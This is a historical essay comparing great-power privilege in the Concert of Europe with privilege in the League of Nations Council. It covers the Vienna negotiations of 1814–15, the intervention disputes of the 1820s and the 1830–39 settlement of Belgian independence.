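# Great-power privilege in the Concert of Europe and the League of Nations Council

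## What the Concert and the League Council were, and what privilege meant in each

The Concert of Europe was the great powers' practice, from 1815, of settling European questions together in congresses and conferences. The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations by a treaty, the Covenant, which came into force on 10 January 1920. The League's small executive body, the Council, had permanent members and members that the other states elected for a term. Both arrangements gave the strongest states rights in managing peace that weaker states lacked. In the Concert these rights came mainly from custom and military strength, while in the League they were written into the Covenant, which also bound the strong states to the same obligations as other members. Japan and Italy, both permanent members of the Council, broke those obligations and left the League in the 1930s.

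### The great powers of 1815, 1878 and 1920

A great power is a state that the other leading states treat as entitled to a say in every major question of peace and territory. An army helps, but the status depends on recognition, so a state could gain it through negotiation as well as war.

In 1815 the great powers were Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, which had led the war against Napoleon and signed the Quadruple Alliance on 20 November. In 1818, at the congress of Aix-la-Chapelle, they admitted France, their defeated enemy. Defence-in-Depth's *The Concert of Europe* (2014) dates the later admissions: the Ottoman Empire in 1856, Italy in 1867, and the new German Reich in Prussia's place in 1871. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the great powers were therefore Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. The Ottoman Empire had formally belonged to the Concert for 22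 years, but the others did not treat it as a great power at Berlin, where they rearranged its Balkan provinces.

The First World War changed the list again. Article 4 of the Covenant gave Council seats to "the Principal Allied and Associated Powers" without naming them. The United States Senate's conditions for ratifying the peace treaty, as given in Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021), list the four principal powers besides the United States as Great Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The Senate then refused its consent in March 1920, and the American seat stayed empty. Austria-Hungary no longer existed, and Germany and Soviet Russia were outside the League. Of the five powers of the early Concert, only Britain and France sat on the Council when it first met.

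### A habit of meeting and a permanent organisation

The Concert had no charter, no secretariat and no written rule for joining. The nearest thing to a constitution was Article VI of the Quadruple Alliance, in which the four allies promised to "renew their meeting at fixed periods" but did not specify the periods or create a body to arrange the meetings. The regular congresses broke down in 1822, and after that the powers met in response to crises. Defence-in-Depth counts 26 meetings between Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818 and London in 1913.

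Historians disagree about how long the Concert lasted. Some say it ended in the 1820s, when the powers quarrelled over revolts in Italy, and others say it ended in 1914. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define the Concert. The congresses that the allies planned in 1815 lasted a few years, while the expectation that the great powers would confer before anyone changed Europe's borders lasted, with long interruptions, for most of a century.

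The Concert operated partly through law, since the powers put their decisions into treaties. On one reading of the Final Act of the Congress of Vienna, nobody could alter the boundaries of 1815 without the consent of the Act's eight signatories. But no treaty defined in general terms which states were great powers or what that status entitled them to do.

The League's founders wrote such things down. The Covenant, which UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919) prints in full, has 26 articles and provides for three organs:

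- The Assembly was the full body. Every member state had one vote there and could send up to three representatives.
- The Council consisted of the principal powers and, at first, four other members that the Assembly selected. Each had one representative and one vote.
- The Secretariat was a permanent staff at Geneva under a Secretary-General.

A self-governing state could join the League if two-thirds of the Assembly agreed. A member could leave on two years' notice, provided it had fulfilled its international obligations by then. The Council met far more often than the Concert had. *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the annotated edition from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, records 107 Council sessions between 16 January 1920 and 14 December 1939. A routine Council session is hardly equivalent to a European congress, but the difference in frequency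 gives some idea of what a standing body changed.

On paper, the permanent members of the Council had few privileges. Their votes counted no more than Belgium's or Brazil's. Articles 3 and 4 gave the Assembly and the Council the same broad competence over anything that affected the peace of the world, so no subject was reserved for the great powers. A League member without a Council seat could also sit as a member whenever the Council discussed a matter that specially affected its interests. No rule of the Concert gave a small state as much. Permanent members did have continuity, because they never had to stand for election.

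Permanent seats on the Council did not match members' financial contributions either. In 1921 the Assembly adopted a scale for sharing the League's expenses, which it in effect withdrew a year later. According to the Office of the Historian's notes, the British Empire and France were to pay 90 units each under this scale, and Italy and Japan 65 each. China and India, which had no permanent seats, were also to pay 65 each.

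### Equality in law and rank in practice

The special position of the great powers was hard to reconcile with sovereign equality, a principle that most lawyers of the time professed. It holds that all states have the same basic legal rights and that no state has to obey a rule it has not accepted. The term itself came slightly later. Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter* quotes it from the Moscow Declaration of 30 October 1943, in which four Allied governments called for a new world organisation. The idea was much older. In 1916 the American Institute of International Law declared that "Every nation is in law the equal of every other nation".

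Gerry Simpson, an international lawyer, split this principle into parts in a book on the subject, *Great powers and outlaw states* (2004). A long blog review, *Great Powers and Outlaw States: a Review* (2008), sets them out:

- Formal equality is equality before a court: whatever rights a state has, it can assert them there on the same footing as any other.
- Legislative equality means that a state's consent is necessary to bind it, and that no state has more influence than another in making the law.
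- Existential equality is the right of each state to choose its own political, social and economic arrangements.

Great-power privilege mostly reduced legislative equality, because a few states made settlements that others had to accept. Sometimes it also undermined existential equality. In the Troppau Protocol of 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to bring states that had undergone a threatening revolution back into line, by force if necessary, which made a country's form of government a matter for its stronger neighbours.

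Simpson calls the resulting order legalised hegemony. As he restates the definition in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2012), lesser states recognise the superior standing of a powerful few as a political fact, and this recognition gives the few constitutional privileges, rights and duties. The few deal with one another roughly as equals. The 2008 review identifies four requirements in this definition: a legal basis, equality among the great powers, a hegemony that they impose from above and the others consent to from below, and joint action by great powers that have an interest in the system as a whole. Dominance alone is not enough. The United States and the Soviet Union were far more powerful than any other state during the Cold War, but on Simpson's account they did not exercise legalised hegemony because they did not manage the system together.

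The League Council's design met most of this definition. Article 4 provided the legal basis, the rule of one vote each made the permanent members equal, and the smaller states consented when they joined. The design could not guarantee joint action, because Britain, France, Italy and Japan could still want different things.

The reviewer's main objection starts from this same difficulty. Great powers usually have divergent interests, and they often disagree about whether the existing order deserves support at all. Simpson grants that the Vienna system lasted less than fifty years, so such an order may have operated only for short periods. The objection weakens the idea of a lasting partnership among strong states more than it weakens the constitutional half of the definition, since the permanent members kept their rights under the Covenant even in years when they worked against each other.

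Writers have also disagreed about whether the Concert was a matter of law at all. The 2008 review reports several answers from international lawyers. Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote a standard treatise, held that the great powers were politically superior but legally equal to other states. Some thought the hierarchy plainly broke the law, while others argued that the smaller states' consent had remedied the breach. Some gave up on equality and said that no international organisation could work without privileged members. Delisle Burns, in *Sovereign States*, compared the equality of states to "the almost fictitious equality of the rich and the poor" within a country, and added that once the great powers agreed, the opinion of the others was negligible. More recently, *The legacy of the wars for the international system* has described the Vienna order as both truly collective and imperial, with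 notions of hierarchy built into it.

Oppenheim's distinction leaves out the treaties. A border that five governments drew in London became the legal border of the state concerned, whatever the source of their authority. Simpson's term describes this better. But smaller states did not simply acquiesce. They had equal votes at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907, and according to the 2008 review, the plan for a permanent arbitral court failed because they resisted a privileged position for the great powers. Their consent therefore depended partly on the setting, because they could refuse where they had a vote, and in the Concert they usually had none.

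### Four kinds of privilege

"Privilege" covers several quite different advantages, and a state could hold one without the others.

One privilege of the great powers in the Concert of Europe was the power to decide for other states. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, they redrew the map of the Balkans, and the Balkan governments had no vote on the result.

Another privilege was the power to block a decision. Article 5 of the Covenant required the agreement of every member represented at the meeting for most decisions, so a state with a permanent seat could block them at any Council meeting it attended. Elected members had the same power, but only until their terms ended, whereas the great powers' seats did not expire.

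A state could also be exempt from a rule that applied to others. Article 21 of the Covenant protected "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine", the policy by which the United States warned European powers off the Americas. Germany, by contrast, had obligations to the other parties under the Covenant before it became a member in 1926, because it had ratified the peace treaty that contained the Covenant. The Office of the Historian notes that these obligations were not reciprocal.

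Finally, a state could obtain release from an obligation it had already accepted. Russia agreed in 1856 to keep no navy in the Black Sea, but announced in 1870 that it no longer considered itself bound. In 1871 the other powers agreed to end the restriction. Unlike an exempt state, which bargains before the rule exists, a state that seeks release has already made a promise on which others may have relied.

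### Why it matters whether privilege is written down

Some of these advantages rested on a legal text and others on power alone. The difference is clearest when a privileged state breaks the rules.

The Concert had no procedure for such a case. Austria and Prussia, two of the five original powers, invaded Denmark in 1864. A conference in London failed to settle the war, and the belligerents ended it with a treaty among themselves. The other powers could not suspend Austria or Prussia, because the Concert had no formal membership, so they had to choose between fighting them and accepting the outcome. The closest thing to a penalty was to act without the offender, as the other four powers did in 1840 when France backed Egypt's ruler against the Ottoman sultan. This worked because together they were stronger than France, and within months a new French government was cooperating with them again.

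The Covenant gave the other members rules they could invoke against a great power. When the Assembly found against Japan over Manchuria on 24 February 1933, only Japan voted no, and its vote did not count because Article 15 excluded the votes of parties to the dispute. In October 1935 the members of the Council found that Italy had broken Article 12 by invading Ethiopia. Article 16 allowed the Council to expel a member that had violated the Covenant if all the other members represented there agreed, so a permanent seat did not protect a member from expulsion. The Soviet Union, a permanent member since 1934, was expelled under this provision on 14 December 1939, after attacking Finland.

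Written privilege thus came with conditions, and other states could say with some authority that a great power had broken them. They could take away its vote on the question and even its seat, but not its army. Article 16 obliged members to cut off trade with a state that went to war in breach of the Covenant, but the Council could only recommend what military force each government should contribute. Japan kept Manchuria and Italy occupied Ethiopia. Both then gave notice of withdrawal, giving up their legal privilege but keeping the power that had earned it. The Office of the Historian judges that they withdrew to free themselves from the Covenant's obligations.

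A legal right can also outlast the strength behind it. Simpson observed that in 1945 the great powers wanted privilege in the United Nations Security Council to follow power only up to a point, and did not want to lose their rights if they later grew weaker.

The table gives the main dates from the Vienna settlement to the last session of the League Council.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1815 | Congress of Vienna; Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia sign the Quadruple Alliance |
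| 1818 | France joins the great powers at Aix-la-Chapelle |
| 1822 | Regular congresses end; later meetings follow particular crises |
| 1830–39 | The powers settle the separation of Belgium from the Netherlands |
| 1856 | Congress of Paris ends the Crimean War; the Concert admits the Ottoman Empire |
| 1871 | Russia obtains release from the Black Sea restrictions |
| 1878 | Congress of Berlin redraws the Balkans |
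| 1914 | The First World War ends the Concert |
| January 1920 | The Covenant comes into force; the Council holds its first session |
| 1923 | Italy occupies the Greek island of Corfu |
| September 1926 | Germany enters the League with a permanent seat |
| 1933 | Japan (March) and Germany (October) give notice of withdrawal |
| September 1934 | The Soviet Union enters with a permanent seat |
| October 1935 | Council members find that Italy has broken the Covenant; sanctions follow, until July 1936 |
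| December 1937 | Italy gives notice of withdrawal |
| December 1939 | The League expels the Soviet Union; the Council holds its last session |

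## How five powers took charge of the 1815 settlement

The Peace of Paris, which ended the war with France on 30 May 1814, provided for a general congress at Vienna. Every state that had taken part in the war could send delegates, and more than 200 states and princely houses did so. The full congress never opened, and a few ministers settled the main territorial questions in private. The other governments then accepted the results.

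### The allies' plan of September 1814

Ministers of Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia began meeting in Vienna on 15 September, eight days before the French delegation arrived. They agreed at once to make the decisions themselves, but found it harder to decide how to tell everyone else. Among this report's sources, the fullest account of these talks is *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, which the British historian Webster wrote in 1918 for officials preparing for the next peace conference.

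Wilhelm von Humboldt, one of the Prussian delegates, wanted to announce that the four allies, France and Spain would direct the congress. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, wanted much the same result with less offence. He proposed to call all the delegates together once and manage the voting so that they themselves handed control to these six powers. He thought the smaller states might tolerate the arrangement but would protest if it was "recorded to their humiliation in the face of Europe". He was not sure enough of the vote to insist on his plan.

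On 22 September the four signed a protocol under which they would first settle among themselves what to do with the territories conquered from Napoleon, then inform France and Spain, and only then the congress. They cited a secret article of the Peace of Paris as their authority, reading it broadly enough to cover all the conquered land. Castlereagh found the wording too hostile to France, so he added a declaration that the four would treat France and Spain as friendly powers. He also reserved the right to disagree with his three partners.

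The committee of six had no treaty basis. Its members would sit on it because they were, in Castlereagh's phrase, "Powers of the first order". Webster suggests that this may have been the first time anyone claimed rights for great powers as such, independent of any treaty.

### Talleyrand's appeal to public law

France's delegate was Talleyrand, foreign minister of the restored king, Louis XVIII. On 30 September the four invited him and the Spanish delegate, Labrador, to hear a softened version of their plan. The document they showed him referred to "the allies". Talleyrand asked whom they were allied against, now that there was peace. He refused to consider the document, and the ministers withdrew it.

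Talleyrand then argued in a formal note that the congress existed because of the Peace of Paris, which eight states had signed: the four allies, France, Spain, Portugal and Sweden. In his view, only those eight could prepare the congress, and even they needed its approval for what they did. Whatever the four allies had agreed privately since May did not bind anyone else. Friedrich von Gentz, the Austrian official who acted as secretary, complained that Talleyrand and the Spanish envoy, Labrador, had "furiously" upset and torn up the allies' plans. The French site Amis de Talleyrand reproduces the passage.

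The four dropped the committee of six, for which they could cite no document, and accepted the eight signatories as the formal directing body, the Committee of Eight. But they would not let the congress meet until they were ready. On 8 October Talleyrand agreed to postpone it until 1 November, in return for a phrase promising that the congress would follow the principles of public law. At the end of October he proposed a general committee representing all the sovereigns, with smaller committees on Poland, Saxony, Switzerland and Italy, and a full congress to consider their work. The four refused. On 18 November the Committee of Eight postponed the opening again, this time without naming a date.

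The rule Talleyrand drafted for deciding who could send delegates suited his king. It would have admitted the king of Saxony, whom France wanted to save, and excluded Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law, who still ruled Naples and whom France wanted to remove. His argument still had force. When he asked where the four powers got their authority, they could cite only their own reading of a secret article, and they changed their plan because of his challenge. However, much of the famous scene of 30 September comes from his own letters, and Webster thinks later writers made too much of it. The real negotiations were already going on elsewhere, without Talleyrand.

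### Saxony, and people as units of compensation

Those negotiations concerned Poland and Saxony. Russian troops held the Duchy of Warsaw, which Napoleon had created from Prussian and Austrian shares of partitioned Poland. Tsar Alexander I wanted nearly all of it for a Polish kingdom with himself as king. Prussia would then need compensation for its lost Polish provinces, and it asked for all of Saxony, whose king had fought on Napoleon's side. When Alexander spoke of those who had betrayed the cause of Europe, Talleyrand answered that this was "a question of date", since Russia, Prussia and Austria had all been Napoleon's allies at some point.

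Castlereagh first proposed that Britain and Austria let Prussia annex Saxony if Prussia helped them hold Russia back in Poland. The Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, consented on 22 October, on condition that the plan succeeded in Poland. The plan soon collapsed. Alexander confronted the Austrian and Prussian ministers in front of their monarchs, and the Prussian king, Frederick William III, gave in to him. Austria then withdrew its offer. The king of Saxony, whose right even to have an envoy at Vienna was in dispute, declared that he would cede nothing.

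By late December the four were close to war. In the middle of this they appointed a committee to count people.

The Statistical Committee was Castlereagh's idea. Russia had secretly promised in 1813 to restore Prussia to its 1805 position, and the negotiators treated this largely as a matter of counting the subjects Prussia had lost and finding it the same number elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that Prussia gave up Polish districts with 1,000,000 inhabitants and had so far received 600,000 in the Rhineland. It could then claim another 400,000, and it made no difference to the calculation whether they were Saxons, Westphalians or anyone else.

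Castlereagh and Metternich had wanted the committee to consider the wealth of each province and the "quality" of its inhabitants as well as their number. Prussia objected, and the committee received strict orders to count only the inhabitants. Talleyrand protested that this made a person in Poland equal in value to one in rich Saxony or on the Rhine. His objection was economically sound, but Webster points out that the statisticians had no way to measure such differences. The simpler rule favoured Prussia, which could give up poor Polish districts and claim the same number of people in richer German ones.

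The powers appointed the committee on 24 December 1814, and it reported on 19 January 1815 with population figures for all the territories in question. Many of these territories had never had a systematic census, so the committee relied largely on unofficial sources. Hoffmann, a Prussian statistician, did most of the work, and the results mainly confirmed the Prussian figures. The committee had two conflicting estimates for the Duchy of Warsaw and used their average.

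The figures made a bargain possible, but the powers first had to avoid war. At their formal meetings in late December, Castlereagh and Metternich demanded that France join the talks, and Prussia resisted. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty in which they agreed to fight together against Russia and Prussia if necessary. Prussia gave way within a week. On 9 January Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to admit France, and the Committee of Five held its first meeting on 12 January.

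Castlereagh then negotiated the compromises one by one and had settled the main ones by 13 February. Prussia received about three-fifths of Saxony instead of all of it, along with large territories in western Germany and part of the Duchy of Warsaw. The king of Saxony kept the rest of his kingdom, and Russia took most of the Duchy. No one consulted the inhabitants, and the fierce dispute over the question in German newspapers had no material effect on the ministers.

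### What France did once it was inside

After Talleyrand joined the Committee of Five, he stopped asking for a general congress, and Webster records that "no more was heard of the rights of the small Powers". The Five came to run the settlement, meeting 41 times while the Committee of Eight met nine times. Spain, which the four had counted among the leading powers in September, had no seat on the Committee of Five.

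Webster puts France's admission down mainly to the quarrel among the other four powers, which seems right. Talleyrand's legal case had won him only a committee with little to do in October 1814, when the four were still united on procedure. His case was the same in January 1815, but by then two of them needed French help against the other two. Revue Politique rejects the historian Guglielmo Ferrero's argument that Talleyrand rebuilt Europe. On its account, France's isolation after Napoleon's return in March 1815 wiped out whatever influence Talleyrand had gained, and the Concert was the work of Metternich, Castlereagh and perhaps Alexander.

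The effect on the smaller states was much the same either way. Their most powerful advocate had been Talleyrand, who represented France, a large state without a seat. He lost interest in their cause when France was given one.

### Signing for the rest of Europe

The Committee of Eight continued to handle general subjects, such as international rivers, the rank of diplomats and the slave trade. On 13 March 1815, after Napoleon had escaped from Elba, it issued a declaration against him in the name of all Europe, though other states had not asked it to speak for them. Count Münster, the delegate of Hanover, wrote that people were reasonably asking by what right Sweden and Portugal decided for Sardinia, Denmark or Bavaria. The kings of Denmark and Bavaria, who were in Vienna at the time, took it as an insult.

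The Final Act of 9 June 1815 brought the separate agreements together in a treaty of 121 articles. The Eight reserved the right to sign for themselves and invited all other states to accede. This was partly for practical reasons, as Münster calculated that having every court sign would have required exchanging more than 1,600 ratifications. The single treaty also put pressure on the smaller states, because a government that wanted protection for its own frontiers had to accept all the others in the Act, including any it disliked. Nearly every state in Europe eventually acceded, though the Pope and the Ottoman sultan did not.

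The allies decided in principle at Paris in 1814 to give the old republic of Genoa to the kingdom of Sardinia, and the Committee of Eight later ratified the transfer. Genoa had sent one of its senators to Vienna, but he did not change the outcome.

Spain refused to sign because it thought the treaty entirely neglected its interests. The other seven signed without it, and the settlement went into force. Spain's refusal was lawful but gave it no influence over the result, and it accepted the treaty in 1817.

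### From one congress to a series

The Final Act did not require the powers to meet again or to defend it together. In February 1815 Castlereagh had proposed a public declaration that they would unite, with arms if necessary, against any state that disturbed the settlement. Gentz drafted one, but the plan lapsed after Napoleon's return and a failed attempt to include the Ottoman Empire. By 1818 Castlereagh himself was arguing that the Vienna treaty was an ordinary one, under which a state harmed by a breach could go to war but the others had not promised to help.

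The lasting arrangement came from Article VI of the Quadruple Alliance, in which the four allies agreed to continue cooperating after the war that had united them. They would meet regularly to discuss their common interests and how to keep the peace of Europe, subjects broad enough to cover almost anything.

The settlement also changed what alliances were for. In *The Conduct of Conduct*, Kevin McMillan (2007) argues that eighteenth-century states usually allied against a particular rival in exchange for specific favours, whereas after 1815 governments often used an alliance to stay close to a partner they were worried about, so that they could restrain it. He finds this practice in more than a dozen alliances and agreements between 1815 and 1848, but claims only that governments kept trying it and says that it often failed.

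At Aix-la-Chapelle in the autumn of 1818, the four allies agreed to withdraw their occupying armies from France and admitted it to their meetings as an equal. As a hedge, they also renewed the Quadruple Alliance against France in a secret protocol of 15 November, which they showed in confidence to the French minister, the Duc de Richelieu.

The five powers kept this congress to themselves; Metternich feared that Spain would side with Russia if invited. Alexander proposed a much wider union in which all the signatories of the Vienna treaties would guarantee one another's territory and ruling governments, with an international army built around the Russian one. Castlereagh refused to commit Britain to suppressing revolutions, and he thought that admitting the smaller states would bring intrigue and confusion. A universal guarantee would have given small states a place in the system, but also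 given Russian troops a reason to march across Europe.

At Aix-la-Chapelle, the five powers promised in a protocol that when a future meeting dealt with the affairs of other states, those states could take part. This partly answered the complaint that Talleyrand had made in 1814 and then abandoned. But it only gave a state a hearing on its own affairs, with no vote on the result and no part in other business. Even at Aix-la-Chapelle, the five sometimes acted without waiting for a hearing. At Denmark's request, they sent the king of Sweden a peremptory demand that he meet his treaty obligations, and they unanimously rejected the ruler of Hesse's petition to call himself a king.

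### Agreement on rank, disagreement on intervention

In 1820, revolutions in Spain and Naples forced their kings to accept constitutions, and the five powers had to decide what their alliance allowed them to do in response.

Castlereagh was the first to respond after Alexander pressed for joint action on Spain. In a State Paper of May 1820, he argued that the allies had united to free Europe from French conquest and to guard the territorial settlement, not to supervise how other countries governed themselves. He accepted that a revolution could justify intervention if it directly threatened another state, but held that each case needed its own justification.

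In November 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia took the opposite position in the Troppau Protocol, which treated revolution itself as the offence. They again claimed a right to intervene in a circular of 8 December, and Castlereagh protested in his own circular on 19 January 1821.

Britain and the three powers differed less in practice than in principle. Castlereagh did not object to Austria sending an army to Naples, because he regarded the unrest there as a danger to Austria and its Italian neighbours that Austria could deal with on its own account. He objected to Austria acting in the name of Europe, under a rule that the three powers could apply anywhere. His position spared Britain a commitment and avoided a precedent for intervening in other countries, but it offered the Neapolitans very little protection.

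The powers dealt with Naples at Laibach, now Ljubljana, between January and May 1821. They invited its king, Ferdinand I, supposedly to mediate between his people and the allies. Once out of the country, he repudiated his promises to his subjects, and an Austrian army occupied Naples with the congress's approval. The powers had promised in 1818 that states could take part in talks about their own affairs, but Naples was represented by the king its constitution was meant to restrain. Austrian troops also put down a revolt in Piedmont that spring.

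Britain sent only its ambassador in Vienna, Lord Stewart, to watch the proceedings. Metternich wanted the intervention to look unanimous and tried to get Stewart to sign a text that would have committed Britain to the Troppau principles. When this failed, the other side tried to exclude Stewart, arguing that he lacked full powers. He had his protest entered in the official record. The closing declaration of 12 May carried the names of Austria, Prussia and Russia, but not those of Britain or France.

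In these quarrels, none of the five disputed another's rank, but they disagreed about whether it gave them a right to change other countries' governments, and they had no procedure for settling the question. Castlereagh also had reasons to keep the disagreement quiet. According to McMillan, he worried in the summer of 1822 that a conference on Spain would expose how far Britain and Russia had diverged over the Ottoman Empire. He and Metternich had been relying on the alliance to restrain Alexander there, and an open split would have deprived them of that influence.

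Castlereagh died that August, and the Duke of Wellington went to the congress at Verona in his place. France was now ready to act against the Spanish constitutional government. Austria, Prussia and Russia supported France, but Wellington refused to commit Britain. Britain stayed neutral when a French army invaded Spain in April 1823 and restored King Ferdinand VII to absolute power within the year. France, which allied troops had occupied until 1818, was using its place among the great powers to occupy Spain.

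## Settlements imposed on Belgium and the Netherlands in 1830–39 and on the Balkans in 1878

In 1818 the great powers promised to let states take part in talks about their own affairs. They kept only loosely to that promise at the London conference on Belgium, which ran with long breaks from 1830 to 1839, and at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. At both meetings they drew borders for smaller states and attached conditions to their independence. The smaller states had little say in the terms, but some improved their position by refusing to comply.

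### The Belgian revolt and the seats in London

The Congress of Vienna had joined Belgium to the Dutch provinces under King William I as a barrier against France. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium*, a chapter published in 2025, sets out the main Belgian grievances. Three and a half million Belgians had the same number of seats in the lower house as two and a half million Dutch. The Belgians also carried half the national debt, although before the union the Dutch had owed twelve times as much as the Belgians. Riots broke out in Brussels on 25 August 1830, and by late October the rebels held the whole country except Maastricht, Luxembourg and Antwerp.

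William asked the powers to intervene. Prussia moved troops to the border but waited for British approval, and France made clear that it would respond if Prussia marched. Fuehr, a commentator of the First World War era, thought the powers would have sent an army to help William a few years earlier, but that fear of a European war stopped them in 1830. Instead, they opened a conference in London on 4 November. Lord Palmerston, who became British foreign secretary that month, chaired it for most of its duration.

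On the first day the five powers cited their promise of 1818 and invited the Dutch ambassador to join them. He took his seat, but after a few meetings they stopped telling him when they met. After that, they occasionally called in the Dutch delegates to answer questions or hand over papers. The delegates complained in a note of 14 December 1831, which the Belgian Chambre des Représentants published a month later. According to the note, the five had argued that written statements were enough because the 1818 protocol did not specify how a state should take part.

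The Dutch replied that this gave them only a consultative voice, and not even that on several serious clauses, which the conference had never raised with them in advance. One clause gave Belgium a share in supervising the pilots and buoys on a Dutch river, and another allowed it to build a road or canal across Dutch territory. The note gives only the Dutch side of the quarrel, but in its account the powers defended themselves by arguing about what the promise meant and did not dispute how they had treated the delegates.

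The Belgians gained from the same procedure. The conference began by demanding that both sides stop fighting, which in effect recognised the rebels as a party to the conflict. It then received envoys from their provisional government, led by the lawyer Sylvain Van de Weyer. *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* (2025) calls this a true novelty in conference diplomacy. The envoys could argue their case but had no part in the decision. In practice, the revolutionary government had much the same standing in London as the Dutch king, although every government in Europe recognised him and none yet recognised it.

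### "Europe too has its own right"

On 20 December 1830 the five powers accepted that the union had failed and agreed to arrange Belgium's independence. A month later they drew up the Bases of Separation, under which the Netherlands would keep the territory it had held in 1790, William would keep Luxembourg, and Belgium would take on about half of the joint debt.

They also declared Belgium perpetually neutral, as Palmerston had proposed, to keep it out of French hands. The French delegate, Talleyrand, had spoken up for the small states at Vienna in 1814, but he now asked for Belgian territory as compensation for France. Palmerston was determined that France should not get "even a cabbage garden or a vineyard".

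William accepted the Bases on 18 February 1831. The Belgian National Congress had already protested against them, and the five powers replied in a protocol of 19 February. They wrote that every nation had its own rights, "but Europe too has its own right" (as translated in *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire*).

The five powers began their argument with the events of 1814, when allied armies occupied Belgium and France renounced its claim. The powers had then disposed of the country by joining it to the Netherlands for the sake of the European balance. Now that the union had broken down, they claimed both a right and a duty to find another arrangement that served the same purpose. They argued that Belgium was entering a Europe whose treaties were already in force, and that becoming a state did not entitle it to alter them, just as a change of government did not release an old state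 from its promises. They concluded that the January terms were "irrevocable" and that they would recognise Belgium only within those borders.

The comparison with a change of government is the argument's weak point, because a state that changes its government remains bound by promises it made itself, whereas Belgium had promised nothing. The five powers were asking it to accept treaties that other governments had made about its territory, while reserving for themselves the right to interpret those treaties.

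France objected on different grounds. Talleyrand had signed the protocol against his government's policy, and the foreign minister, Horace Sébastiani, sent a correction that accepted the borders as fair but protested against any principle that would justify armed intervention in a state's internal affairs.

### How refusal changed the terms

The terms, though declared irrevocable, lasted about four months. In February the Belgian congress chose as king the Duke of Nemours, a son of the French king, Louis Philippe. Palmerston warned that acceptance would mean war, and Louis Philippe declined on his son's behalf. The next candidate was Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to the British royal family. He would take the throne only if the Belgians first reached an agreement with the powers.

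Because Britain wanted Leopold, the Belgians could bargain. In May Palmerston met Leopold and two Belgian negotiators at Marlborough House in London and worked out a new draft without the Dutch king or the three eastern powers, Austria, Prussia and Russia. The conference adopted the draft as the Eighteen Articles on 26 June. The articles reopened the question of Luxembourg and reduced Belgium's share of the debt. The Belgian congress accepted them on 9 July.

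William refused the Eighteen Articles. His delegates later argued that the Articles were only a proposal, which lapsed when he refused it, and that the Bases had become a binding agreement between him and the five powers when he accepted them. This argument was correct by the powers' own account of the Bases.

William also sent an army, which defeated the poorly equipped Belgians in August 1831 and within days had retaken most of what he had lost. A French army then marched towards Brussels, and the Dutch withdrew. Palmerston had agreed to the French intervention but refused France's demands for territory and insisted that its troops leave.

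William's campaign failed to reconquer Belgium, but it won him better terms because it showed that Belgium could not defend itself. Russia had also put down a revolt in Poland by then and was free to support him more firmly. In October the conference produced the Twenty-Four Articles. A British newspaper report from that month, reprinted in *Belgium secedes from the Netherlands* (2020), described them as a final treaty "determined on by the Five Powers". The Articles took much of Limburg and part of Luxembourg away from Belgium and charged it 8,400,000 florins a year for the debt.

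Leopold protested that he had become king on the basis of the Eighteen Articles and considered abdicating. But the Belgian lower house voted 59 to 38 to authorise him to sign, and the Senate agreed by 35 to 8. The preamble to the authorising law described the treaty as "imposed" on Belgium and Holland. Belgium and the five powers signed the treaty on 15 November 1831.

| Terms | Territory in dispute | Belgium's share of the debt | Response |
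|---|---|---|---|
| Bases of Separation, January 1831 | The Netherlands returns to its 1790 borders; William keeps Luxembourg | About half | William accepts, Belgium refuses |
| Eighteen Articles, June 1831 | Luxembourg is open to negotiation | Each country takes back its old debts and they share the joint ones | Belgium accepts, William refuses |
| Twenty-Four Articles, October 1831 | The two countries divide Limburg and Luxembourg | 8.4 million florins a year | Belgium accepts, William refuses until 1838 |
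| Treaties of April 1839 | The same division | 5 million florins a year | Both sign |

### The blockade and the siege of Antwerp

Austria, Prussia and Russia had signed the treaty with Belgium but were slow to ratify it. Tsar Nicholas I did not want to force terms on a fellow monarch, King William of the Netherlands. He sent a trusted envoy, Count Orlov, to The Hague in early 1832, but William would not give way. Austria and Prussia waited to see what Russia would do. All three ratified that spring, with reservations.

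William's garrison still held the citadel of Antwerp. Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, suggested financial pressure on the Dutch instead of force, but Nicholas rejected any measure that would harm William. Britain and France then acted on their own, under a convention of 22 October 1832. McMillan counts this convention among the agreements that governments of the period used to control a partner. Palmerston's conduct supports that reading. He distrusted French intentions in Belgium and preferred a joint operation, in which he could set limits, to a French one.

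The Russian delegates withdrew from the conference, and Prussia protested but did not fight. British and French ships blockaded the Dutch coast while a French army besieged the citadel, which surrendered on 23 December. The blockade cost Dutch merchants millions of pounds and also damaged British trade. In the East Indies, the British admiral and the Dutch governor-general agreed to treat the quarrel as a European matter and left each other's possessions alone.

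Britain and France had thus enforced a decision made by all five powers, over the objections of the other three. The common decision gave them legal cover, but they supplied the ships and soldiers because the result suited them. In a convention of 14 December 1831, Belgium had also agreed to dismantle some of its own border fortresses for the sake of its protectors' security.

### What William gained and lost by waiting

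In May 1833 the Dutch agreed to a truce that opened the Scheldt and Meuse rivers to Belgian traffic, but William would not sign a final treaty for another six years. In the meantime Belgium kept the disputed parts of Limburg and Luxembourg and paid nothing towards the debt.

In March 1838 William unexpectedly offered to accept the terms of 1831. The Belgians were outraged, because they would have to hand over districts they had governed for more than seven years. Leopold appealed to France and to British public opinion. Palmerston answered that the land belonged to another state under existing agreements, but he got the annual debt payment reduced to five million florins, and Leopold gave in.

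The parties signed the final treaties on 19 April 1839. William's treaty with Austria, France, Britain, Prussia and Russia was printed in the official Dutch gazette, the Staatsblad. Its preamble takes the Twenty-Four Articles as the basis of the settlement and records that the five powers' representatives had drawn them up. According to Mowat's *Select Treaties and Documents* (1916), Belgium received western Luxembourg, while William kept the eastern part, including the capital, as a separate grand duchy and also kept Maastricht and all of Limburg east of the Meuse.

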